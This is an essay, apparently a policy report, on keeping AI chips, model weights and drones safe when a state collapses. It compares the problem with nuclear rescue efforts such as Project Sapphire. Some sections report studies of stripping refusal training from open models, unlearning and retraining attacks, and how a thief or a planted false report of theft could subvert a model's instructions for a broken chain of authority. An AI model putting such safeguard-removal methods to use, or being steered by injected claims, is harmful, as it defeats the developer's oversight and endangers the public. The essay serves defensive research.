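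Joint control of Soviet weapons in 1991 rested on a promise to consult, which Yeltsin could apparently cancel by decree. A split key builds the limit into the lock itself. If the weapons had needed a Ukrainian share to launch, Ukraine would have had a veto without asking Russia for a button to block a launch, though Russia is very unlikely to have agreed to this.

### Who gets locked out

A fail-closed lock is most likely to hurt people who follow the rules. If the licence office closed, a hospital that used AI to read scans could lose the service within a month. The engineers defending its network could lose their AI too, while attackers kept using some of the millions of older chips that have no lock.

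Some of this worry is exaggerated, because a licence for high-end AI chips would not switch off ventilators or ordinary computers. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. But many services now rely on AI models in distant data centres, and users may not know which services would stop.

A regulator could exempt hospitals, or give them licences that last for years. Exemptions weaken the lock, because sixteen exempt chips are enough to run a leading model. A safer exemption would let a hospital's chips run indefinitely, but only with its approved software. The lock could also slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. At a tenth of normal speed, the chip could still read some scans, but it could also run a stolen model for an attacker willing to wait.

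The concentration of power is a harder problem. Whoever controlled the licences after a collapse could shut down every data centre that depended on them by withholding renewals for 30 days. A general, a company or a faction of the old government could demand money or obedience in return for renewals. The safeguard itself would create this new danger, which would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

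Splitting the key is the best reply, since no single holder could grant or refuse a licence alone. But any three of the five holders could act together against everyone else or block renewals by refusing to sign. Governments would have to choose holders who are unlikely to collude but would still cooperate every month. They could also limit what the key can do, for instance by making licences for essential services last longer than any likely crisis, but the more they limit the key, the less useful it is for stopping a stolen chip.

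Many states will also refuse to depend on a lock that a foreign government can close. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be secretly tracked or disabled. Nvidia denied that they could. Gomes argues that letting a few countries control access makes poorer ones more dependent and pushes AI use into places where nobody supervises it. He favours controls in the hardware, but under an international institution like the IAEA.

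A share of the key would give such states some protection, and buyers may accept a lock if they cannot get the chips without one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that licensing could allow sales that export rules would otherwise prohibit. That bargain would appeal least to China, which makes its own chips. It might work better with smaller countries that have no chip industry, including some whose governments are most at risk of collapse.

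Armies would probably be the hardest customers to persuade, because a drone that fails to arm could get soldiers killed. American generals made the same objection in the 1960s, and changed their minds when locks let them put weapons where the enemy might capture them. Attack drones risk capture every day. A code that expired a few hours after take-off would stop the enemy from reusing a drone that came down intact, and an army might accept it for that reason alone. Drones looted from a warehouse would then be useless until somebody supplied new codes or replaced their electronics, though a skilled workshop could probably replace the electronics.

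## Safeguards built into the model

Someone who gets past the encryption and the chip locks has a working copy of the model. The developer can then affect what that copy does only through training completed before the theft. Much of what makes a commercial AI service safe runs on the developer's servers or depends on its staff, so it isn't in the weights.

| Protection | Where it is | What happens when somebody takes the weights |
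|---|---|---|
| Bans on abusive accounts | The developer's customer records | Lost at once |
| Filters that check requests and answers | Separate software on the developer's servers | Lost at once, unless the new holder chooses to run them |
| Staff who look for patterns of misuse | The developer's offices | Lost at once |
| Fixes for newly found weaknesses | Later versions of the model | The stolen copy never gets them |
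| Refusals | The weights | Remain until the new holder trains them away |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The weights | Remain until the new holder fills them |
| Instructions about whom to obey | The weights | Remain until the new holder trains them away or deceives the model |

The protections that remain are passive safeguards, and how long they last depends on what the new holder knows how to do.

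### Training a model to refuse

A newly trained language model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a weapon. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. To teach it to refuse, they pair dangerous requests with refusals and adjust the model's weights until it responds that way, but this does not remove the dangerous knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the argument that this training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

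Refusal training relies on users leaving the model's weights alone. Customers who reach the model over the internet do, but someone with a copy of the weights can change any of them.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested open models from Meta and Google that people had altered to remove their refusals. According to the story, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. A version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details. The Financial Times itself removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The software's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million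 times. He had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

These tests show that the altered models stopped refusing, but tampering might also have made them less capable, so their answers could have been wrong. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by counting an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge. The study tampered with 21 open models in nine ways, trying dozens of settings for each, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. Every model could still reach more than 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size did not seem to protect against tampering.

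Hossain and colleagues also found that retraining a model on harmless material weakened its refusals. A lawful successor government that retrained an inherited model for its hospitals or tax office could therefore weaken the refusals without meaning to, and might not notice.

A stolen frontier model would be much bigger than any of these, and retraining it would take more chips than running it, but methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights reduce the number needed. Refusals mainly stop groups without the skill to remove them, and such groups would probably struggle to run a frontier model at all.

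### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. The developer adjusts a finished model's weights so that the model gets worse at predicting dangerous text, or so that such text scrambles its internal signals. At the same time, the developer trains it on ordinary text to preserve everything else.

This assumes that the new holder won't retrain the model for long. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retraining it takes to restore removed knowledge, using small models trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, a model needed about 13 million tokens of biology text to reach ordinary performance in biology, compared with 85 to 92 million for models originally trained without the biology articles.

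Since about 2023, researchers have tried to build models that withstand retraining. Some simulate an attack while they train the model and adjust the weights until the simulated attack fails. Others design the model so that training it towards harmful answers also ruins its general ability. In early results, developers often reported that their defences held for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (single adjustments of the weights). But a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the best defences held for only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them. One of the best-known defences, TAR, also made the model much less useful, lowering its score on a hard test of general knowledge from 0.45 to 0.18.

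Newer defences have the same weakness. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen of them and tested six on four open models, at three training speeds. They trained each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 models became more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the fastest speed, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the attack worked only by damaging the model's general ability.

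Zloczower and colleagues blame the fact that the defender has to commit to a defence before releasing the weights, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. A thief in a working state may have some reason to hurry, but a faction that controls a data centre in a collapsed state can keep training for as long as it has electricity.

The most promising result of 2026 comes from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, by Jin, Ma and colleagues. Their method applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The researchers add new experts to a finished model, then train it so that dangerous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones. The dangerous knowledge gradually collects in the new experts, which the developer deletes before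 publishing the model. A light round of conventional unlearning removes some of what is left.

The results for one model, Qwen3.5, are below. The biology test covers knowledge related to biological weapons, and guessing would score 25 percent.

| Version of the model | Biology test | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After removal of the new experts, and clean-up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
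| The developer fine-tunes the full model, then removes the new experts | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| Somebody fine-tunes the version without them | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Conventional unlearning, then the same fine-tuning | 78.8% | 82.0% |

The 42.8 percent in the paper's summary applies to a developer who still has the dangerous experts attached during fine-tuning. A new holder would have only the stripped model, so the relevant figure is 63 percent. That is 38 points above guessing, compared with 58 for the original model, and the fine-tuning was not aimed at recovering biology. This result is clearly better than conventional unlearning, but a determined holder would presumably recover more. The same test on hacking knowledge had a better result, with the stripped model rising from 28.2 to 35.9 percent, compared with 57.6 for the original.

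Theft poses a bigger problem. Jin and colleagues intend the developer to keep the complete model for approved researchers and publish only the stripped version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design, in which the developer switches separate modules on or off for different customers. Both designs would help if a collapse put published copies into the wrong hands. But a thief who broke into the developer's servers could take the complete model, with the dangerous parts already separated and ready to use.

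### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never sees dangerous material in training, nobody can uncover it in the model later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Their software searched every document for a list of biological terms. The strictest version removed any document containing at least two of them, which was 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder version passed some of those documents to a small AI classifier that decided which to keep. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

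The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one in unrelated subjects. They did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and in one format they did no better than chance. The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier methods had withstood.

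O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and somebody who can do that can usually train for longer. The researchers think the real obstacle is finding good material to train on. The relatively harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would need experts who know what to put in it. Relying on filtering therefore means assuming that the new holder lacks both the material and the specialists. That is a fair assumption about most militias, but a poor one about a foreign intelligence service or a successor state that has inherited a weapons laboratory and its staff.

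Filtering seems to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, deleting individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Roland and colleagues likewise found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened up to 5 billion parameters, but they did not test anything near the size of a frontier model such as Kimi K3, which is 560 times bigger than their largest.

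One objection to filtering is that it may leave a model unable to recognise a dangerous request. Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering could leave models "naive" about malicious uses. Rathi and Radford found some evidence against this, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model. But medical questions are easy to recognise, and a request that hides its purpose might still get through.

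Filtering errors are a more practical difficulty. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98 percent of the dangerous documents, less than half of what it flagged was dangerous. A looser filter would keep more useful science but let more dangerous text through, and models can learn from small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. Roland and colleagues tested a case where only half of the training data was labelled. With filtering alone, the model predicted text on the supposedly missing subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85 percent of the way through training. With their own method, it did only as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through.

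Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer cannot add it to an existing model when a government becomes unstable. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. If somebody stole one of those models, outsiders would have little idea how much harmful information it contained.

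### What filtering cannot keep out

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked the filtered models each question with and without the summary. The models did well when given the summary. Another defence, which disrupts a model's internal signals on dangerous subjects, stopped them from using the summaries. But neither that defence nor any combination of defences the researchers tried withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

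They add that someone who can find the right document may not need an AI model to read it. This is reasonable for a simple fact but less convincing for a long technical project, where a capable model could explain the document, connect it with others and help when something goes wrong. After a collapse, the people holding the model might also have files looted from a laboratory. A filtered model would then be much less of an obstacle than it appears in tests that retrain it without also giving it the missing documents.

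A model that is good at chemistry and reasoning may also be able to work out some of what the filter removed. The published experiments provide little evidence about this, because models with a few billion parameters are not very good at reasoning. The effect could be large in a frontier model and would grow as models improve, the opposite of the trend Rathi and Radford measured.

Hacking is probably the hardest case for filtering training data. The knowledge that makes a biological virus more dangerous appears in a small number of specialised papers, which a filter can look for. Finding a flaw in software requires reading code carefully and noticing what the programmer overlooked, which programmers also do to fix their own mistakes. A model trained without any hacking manuals could still learn to find flaws from millions of ordinary programs. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous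 ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them by any method.

Roland and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both tested models on cybersecurity, but neither group tested whether a model could break into a computer system. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text from cybersecurity papers, while Jin and colleagues got their good results on multiple-choice questions about hacking. A model could fail both tests and still find a flaw in a hospital's software, much as a good mechanic can open a car without having read a book on car theft. Filtering is weakest against hacking. A collapsed state would probably need it most there, because hacking is the ability that makes a stolen frontier model most immediately useful.

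Filtering training data does not make a model unwilling to help. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or readiness to go along with a harmful request. A stolen model with gaps in its knowledge of biology would still try to answer, and might confidently give wrong answers.

### Instructions for a model that has lost its overseers

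A developer can also train a model to behave differently if it learns that somebody has stolen it. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a published document called *Claude's Constitution*. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should stop helping and stay passive if it has strong evidence that its normal chain of authority has broken down, for instance because somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining or shutdown.

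A thief can get around this safeguard fairly easily. Claude is not supposed to resist retraining, so the thief can train the instruction away, just as people train away refusals. Keeping quiet about the theft may also be enough, since a model learns about its situation mostly from the text its holder gives it. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs may not always match the document.

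OpenAI's closest equivalent is its Model Spec. The 2025 versions ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the company building a product on the model, then the user's. They also included rules against pursuing self-preservation or trying to evade shutdown. These rules limit what a model does on its own initiative. They are less useful for deciding whom a stolen model should serve, because the thief writes the product's instructions and can also pretend to be OpenAI.

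**False news of a collapse.** Suppose a hospital uses Claude to help read scans, and an attacker slips a one-paragraph message into the hospital's records saying that Anthropic has collapsed and thieves are running the model. If Claude treated the message as true, it would stop working, and the attacker would succeed in shutting down the service.

A model should rarely believe a message saying that it has been stolen. The message on its own is very weak evidence, because thieves have good reason to hide a theft, and pranksters and attackers have good reason to invent one. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of ten million conversations take place on stolen copies, and that the thief reveals the theft in only one of them. Suppose also that one in every 1,000 ordinary conversations contains a false report of a theft, because someone is writing a novel, testing the model or trying to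 disrupt it. There would then be about 10,000 false reports and one true one.

A model that accepts a news report as evidence that it has been stolen is easy to disable, but one that requires better evidence will almost never react to a real theft. A signed notice from the developer would be harder to fake, but the model would have to rely on software to check the signature, and whoever holds the model controls that software.

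The risk of false news is also the best argument for Anthropic's choice of passivity. If a model wrongly concludes that it has been stolen and stops working, it will inconvenience a hospital that relies on it. If it were instructed to fight back, the same mistake might lead it to delete records or lock out staff, and anyone who could write a convincing lie could trigger this. The drawback of passivity is that the model won't fight back against a real thief either.

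Suppose that the country where a developer is based breaks up, and two governments both claim the company and its models. Each has a court order and the support of some of the company's former managers. Anthropic's approach would probably lead Claude to help neither, because Claude should not choose a new overseer for itself. There is a strong case for this, because if the model decided which government was legitimate, each side would feed it favourable evidence, and software would be settling a political dispute.

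In practice, though, the model's passivity would favour whichever government held the servers and had engineers willing to retrain it. A more scrupulous rival that waited for a court to decide would have a model that did nothing. Ordinary users would lose the service too. Bankruptcy raises a milder version of the same problem, since a buyer with a judge's approval would own the weights lawfully but would not be the company the model was trained to recognise.

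A narrower instruction might do less damage. The model could continue routine work, such as reading scans, but decline anything that would give either side new power. The officers who guarded the strategic warheads in Ukraine behaved a little like this in 1992, when they carried on with their ordinary duties while it was still unsettled which state they served. Their duties were clearer than a model's would be, because hospitals and armies both routinely plan fuel deliveries, and their requests may look the same.

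## Could outsiders secure AI in a failing state?

Locks and training only buy time, and the time is useful only if somebody arrives before it runs out. In 1994 an American team flew to Kazakhstan, packed up enough uranium for more than 20 bombs and took it to Tennessee. A team of engineers might do something similar for a data centre whose government had collapsed. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for this. An AI version of cooperative threat reduction would need five things to be true:

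1. Outsiders can find the dangerous items.
2. Somebody with authority can agree to hand them over.
3. Outsiders can pay and get there in time.
4. They can verify that nothing dangerous is left.
5. They can give the experts other work.

The Kazakh operation, Project Sapphire, is a favourable case because it involved one site, one material and a friendly government.

### Finding the weights, chips and weapons

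Kazakh officials learned about the uranium only after the Soviet Union dissolved, but a large data centre is easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people, and Barnett's plan for restraining AI builds on it. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000.

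For smaller sites, the draft treaty relies on domestic authorities, who would search sales records, interview technicians and send police to look for hidden chips. A collapsed state has nobody to do this. Outsiders would probably find the national data centre but miss two servers in a university basement, which are enough to run a leading model.

Model weights are even harder to secure. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares the control of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones, and that effective controls have mostly focused on physical assets. Outsiders could search a building for drives, but only the staff would know which other servers held copies of the weights.

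Autonomous weapons are somewhere in between, because outsiders can see a large arsenal but not the drones that units have already taken away or copies of the software.

### Getting permission

Kazakhstan's government wanted the uranium gone. Togzhan Kassenova, a researcher quoted in Task & Purpose, thinks Sapphire was possible above all because of "the fundamental trust between the governments". Ukraine also had a government to bargain with, though this took more than two years. Sukhumi had no government that other states recognised, and its uranium disappeared.

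The owner of AI chips may survive the collapse of the state where they are kept. An American cloud company, for example, could still agree to the removal of its servers. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that overseas data centers are subject to the host country's law, and that the host government may be able to force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. A faction claiming to be the new government would probably claim those powers too.

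A foreign developer could similarly ask local staff to delete its model. A national model, however, belongs to the state, so every faction could claim it. Deleting it would also destroy something a later government might want.

Outsiders are least likely to get permission to secure weapons, because commanders in a civil war want to keep their drones. They would have to bargain with whoever controlled the road to where the weapons were stored, or use force. The UN Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto it. An uninvited armed team would look much like an invasion to local people.

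### Arriving in time

Project Sapphire was slow. According to ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, officials in Washington did not at first believe the uranium was highly enriched, and the diplomats had to send samples to convince them. One of them, Bogue, recalled that the project took "well over a year".

The uranium was still there when the Sapphire team arrived. In a year, someone with an ordinary office connection could send out a one-terabyte model nearly 4,000 times. A rescue on Sapphire's timetable would therefore be useless for securing model weights, and even one that began the same day might be too late. Servers are heavy, and looters need days or weeks to empty a data centre, so a fast team could save most of the chips. Small drones would probably be taken sooner, since soldiers can carry them home.

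Money is a smaller obstacle than time. The United States bought the Kazakh uranium, according to Frontline, and could afford a data centre's worth of chips.

### Proving that nothing is left

According to the official report on Sapphire, declassified by the Pentagon's threat reduction agency (DTRA), the plant had 1,032 containers holding about 2,200 kilograms of material, of which roughly 600 kilograms was uranium-235. The team repacked it all into 448 shipping containers. Anyone could later count and weigh these, but that could not rule out uranium the plant had never recorded.

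Inspectors can check chips in a similar way if somebody has an accurate list of serial numbers. Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could write off good chips as scrap and sell them. Inspectors could also count military drones, but not copies of their software. No such check exists for weights, because nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone.

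### Other work for the experts

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the AI research they want to restrict. A failing state would probably have few of these people. Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for paying experts to cooperate. The precedent is awkward because the United States hired the engineers to build rockets, whereas Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research.

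AI specialists should be easier to employ than bomb designers were, since hospitals, banks and software companies all want them. Where they go depends largely on who makes the first offer. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told an American commission on China that Beijing had used both rewards, such as its Thousand Talents Program, and coercion, such as Operation Fox Hunt, on AI researchers. Drone crews outnumber AI researchers, and many of the jobs open to drone crews are in other wars.

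Paying engineers a salary also does not recover model weights they have already copied. It gives them a reason not to sell the weights, but they may keep a copy in case the payments stop.

### A data centre without a government

Suppose a country has one large data centre, a national model and 200 specialists, and its government collapses overnight. The quantities are invented, but the weights, prices and power needs are realistic.

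| What the state has | Amount | What securing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, worth about $310 million | 163 tonnes to move, or about three flights by a large military transport |
| Power supply | 12.5 megawatts | 90,000 litres of diesel a day if the grid fails |
| National model | One terabyte, with backups | Keys, access logs and every drive that holds a copy |
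| Specialists | 200 people | $12 million a year at $5,000 a month each |

Suppose too that the director of the data centre wants foreign help, which is a generous assumption.

The most useful step on the first day is for someone inside to unplug the cables that connect the building to the internet, which takes five minutes and needs no foreigners. The staff will probably do this only if a person they trust phones and asks them to. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours. If the connection stayed up for those 12 hours, a single office-speed line could transmit five copies of the model out of the building.

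When the team arrives, it should pay the guards who are already there, which is quicker than flying in soldiers. Its engineers can then check the servers' serial numbers against a register, if somebody abroad has a copy. If people abroad hold the keys to the encrypted model, they can refuse to release them, and the model will lock when the servers next lose power. If the keys are in the building, the team can move them to a neutral holder but cannot tell who has already copied them.

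From the day it takes control, an outside team can prove what it did with every copy of the model it found, but not that it found every copy. Somebody could have copied the weights without leaving a trace between the last trustworthy log entry and the team's takeover. The exception would be a model whose decryption keys had never been in the country in a form that anyone could copy, because stolen copies would then be unreadable.

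During the first month the team has to decide whether to keep the site running. Scher and colleagues point out that training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. If the engineers replaced the fast network cables with slow ones, hospitals could keep using the national model and nobody could train a large new one. A militia that seized the building could still run the national model. To keep the site running if the grid failed, the team would have to bring in three tankers of diesel a day.

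If the team can't hold the building or supply it with fuel, it should take the chips out. The Sapphire team repacked 1,032 containers in about 24 working days. At that rate, removing 1,250 servers would take 29 working days, or nearly five weeks. Unbolting a server is easier than repacking uranium, so a large crew might be much faster. A team that had to leave early could destroy the chips on site in front of witnesses. Salaries also need to start in this month, before the specialists have to look for other income.

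After a year, the team should be able to account for nearly all the chips. A small gap still matters, because 16 missing chips, 0.16 percent of the total, could run the model. If the rates in the survey of Russian scientists applied here, paying the specialists would cut the number willing to work for a dangerous employer from 50 to 24, but one person with a copy of the model is enough to leak it. The team can shred every drive it has and certify that it did so, but it can't certify that no other copies exist.

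I think the operation would still be worth doing. It would keep thousands of chips from looters, and it might prevent a leak, though nobody could prove that it had. Its sponsors should describe it as a way to reduce the danger and shouldn't announce that the model is secure.

### Is the nuclear analogy misleading?

Hatz found that most of the 43 works in her review don't depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe competition between states. Others use nuclear history as a warning, often citing the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. According to one of the works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered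 giving up control of the world's most important weapon.

Most of the works in her review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, including the agency's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Baker, one of the more optimistic authors, thinks verification could become manageable if it focuses on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. Outsiders can usually notice when reactors, fuel or scientists cross a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. Private companies also dominate AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They would rather governments agree on how to behave than try to restrict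 the technology.

The five premises mostly fail for weights. They are more plausible for a stock of chips, which a team can count, load onto a plane and take away. After a collapse, the failed state cannot keep its promises about behaviour, but other states could still keep theirs. For instance, the United States and China could promise not to buy weights from a collapsed state, which would remove two of the richest buyers.

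McNamara (2024) accepts in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that a poor comparison between nuclear arms and AI can lead to futile policies. He still recommends the Cold War practice of reciprocal risk reduction, in which each side takes safety steps that the other matches.

### Related proposals

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a plan for securing AI in a failing state. Member countries would register their chips, switch off hardware that inspectors could not monitor, and let inspectors confirm that it stayed off. They would also interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. But the plan would work only if every member had a government able to do this, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

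*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal that Hatz describes, is closer to Nunn-Lugar because it involves more of an exchange. Participating states would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and deny essential inputs to countries that did not join.

Some plans would give one international body a monopoly on advanced AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such plans face some of the same obstacles as early plans for international control of atomic energy. The body would at least survive the collapse of one member state, though its laboratory might be in that country.

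### Objections to a rescue

**The rescuers may keep the weights.** A foreign team with access to a national model could copy it. After Sapphire, the United States responded to a similar suspicion by offering to place the uranium under IAEA safeguards to show that it would not reverse the planned dilution, according to *International Safeguarding Sapphire Materials* (1996). A third country can also hold the material. Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same Ulba plant as part of a peace deal, RFE/RL reports.

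Neither arrangement works as well for a file, because a custodian could copy it unseen. It is better to let the team handle only encrypted drives while somebody else holds the keys. Observers from a rival state could also watch, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that cooperation between rivals can expose secrets, improve a rival's AI or give somebody a chance to plant a backdoor. They think research on verification is one of the safer areas for cooperation.

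**Payment may encourage stockpiling.** If outsiders buy dangerous things from failing states, a government might acquire them to sell. The Soviet case is weak evidence on this, because the weapons existed long before the aid. The worry seems small for chips, because a government would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars first, and buyers could offer less than the market price. Stockpiling is a serious objection to paying for weights, because a seller can copy them and sell them again. Outsiders could instead pay for salaries, guards and transport, which are worth nothing to anyone who doesn't intend to cooperate.

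**Rivals may race to the site.** In 1994, American officials believed Iran and Iraq were searching the former Soviet Union for bomb material, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and China might both send teams to a collapsed state's data centre, and each could describe its mission as a rescue. Washington and Moscow both wanted the Soviet warheads in Russia, but no country is as obvious a destination for an AI model left in a collapsed state.

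Diplomacy in 2026 has been discouraging. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February with no replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that nuclear powers are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, though it also suggests that agreements about AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than most. The American and Chinese presidents agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold further government talks on AI. According to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), American media reported that the planned topics included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Both governments presumably want to keep a powerful model away from a militia, and an agreement to destroy its weights might suit them better than a race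 to seize them, which either could lose.

**There may be no rescuers.** A war between the great powers could destroy the governments that would pay for a rescue, or leave them too busy to attempt one. I know of no good reply to this objection. In that case only passive safeguards would help.

### What to arrange beforehand

A successful rescue would depend mostly on preparation before the collapse. The team would need to know what is in the building. Scher and colleagues propose giving governments 120 days to compile a register of all clusters larger than 16 H100s, with each site's location, the types and numbers of chips, and their serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. For a rescue, somebody abroad would need a copy. But looters and hostile armies could also use the register to find the sites, so its keepers would have to guard it well.

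Barnett makes several recommendations that would help:

- Governments should locate existing chips and act against smuggling.
- New chips should have to prove where they are in order to work.
- Small buyers should mostly rent computing power over the internet, so that chips stay in a few large data centres.
- Exporters should send chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept future inspections.
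- The United States and China should tell each other where their major data centres are.

The Chip Security Act would achieve only part of this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, emphasises that it would require location checks without "kill switches", so officials could not use it to shut down a data centre. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the government and industry build test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre. A rescue team could practise there before an emergency.

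Contacts take little effort to establish but are easy to neglect. Experts have proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want more technical experts in unofficial talks, with American national laboratories helping to organise them. Both ideas connect people in working states, but rescuers would also need mobile numbers for the engineers in the failing state, including those on the night shift.

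A government could agree, while it still functions, that named outsiders may legally enter its data centres if it collapses. Deciding when it has collapsed would be difficult, because a neighbouring state that hoped to benefit might declare a collapse too early. The agreement could therefore require several states to agree that the government has collapsed. A new government might still reject the agreement, but the outsiders would have had a legal basis for entering.

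The money should be available before anyone needs it. In its first year, Nunn-Lugar moved far too slowly for this kind of rescue, but a standing fund could pay guards and engineers from the first day and audit the spending later. The fund should also cover visas, and salaries for several years, because many Western grants to Soviet scientists ended after one or two years.

Reducing the number of copies of a model would help more than any of this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that could protect models even from advanced states, with features such as one-way data links. RAND thinks these sites could be built today with proven technology. Barnett and Scher ask whether tight security might be harmful because it makes it harder for other countries to see what a project is doing. That would be a problem in a rescue, since outsiders can't secure a model they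 don't know about, but a confidential register of models could largely solve it.

A fragile state could also rent a model from a company abroad, so that it holds no weights for looters to copy. But states that distrust foreign-controlled chip locks would probably distrust a rented model too, and insist on having their own.
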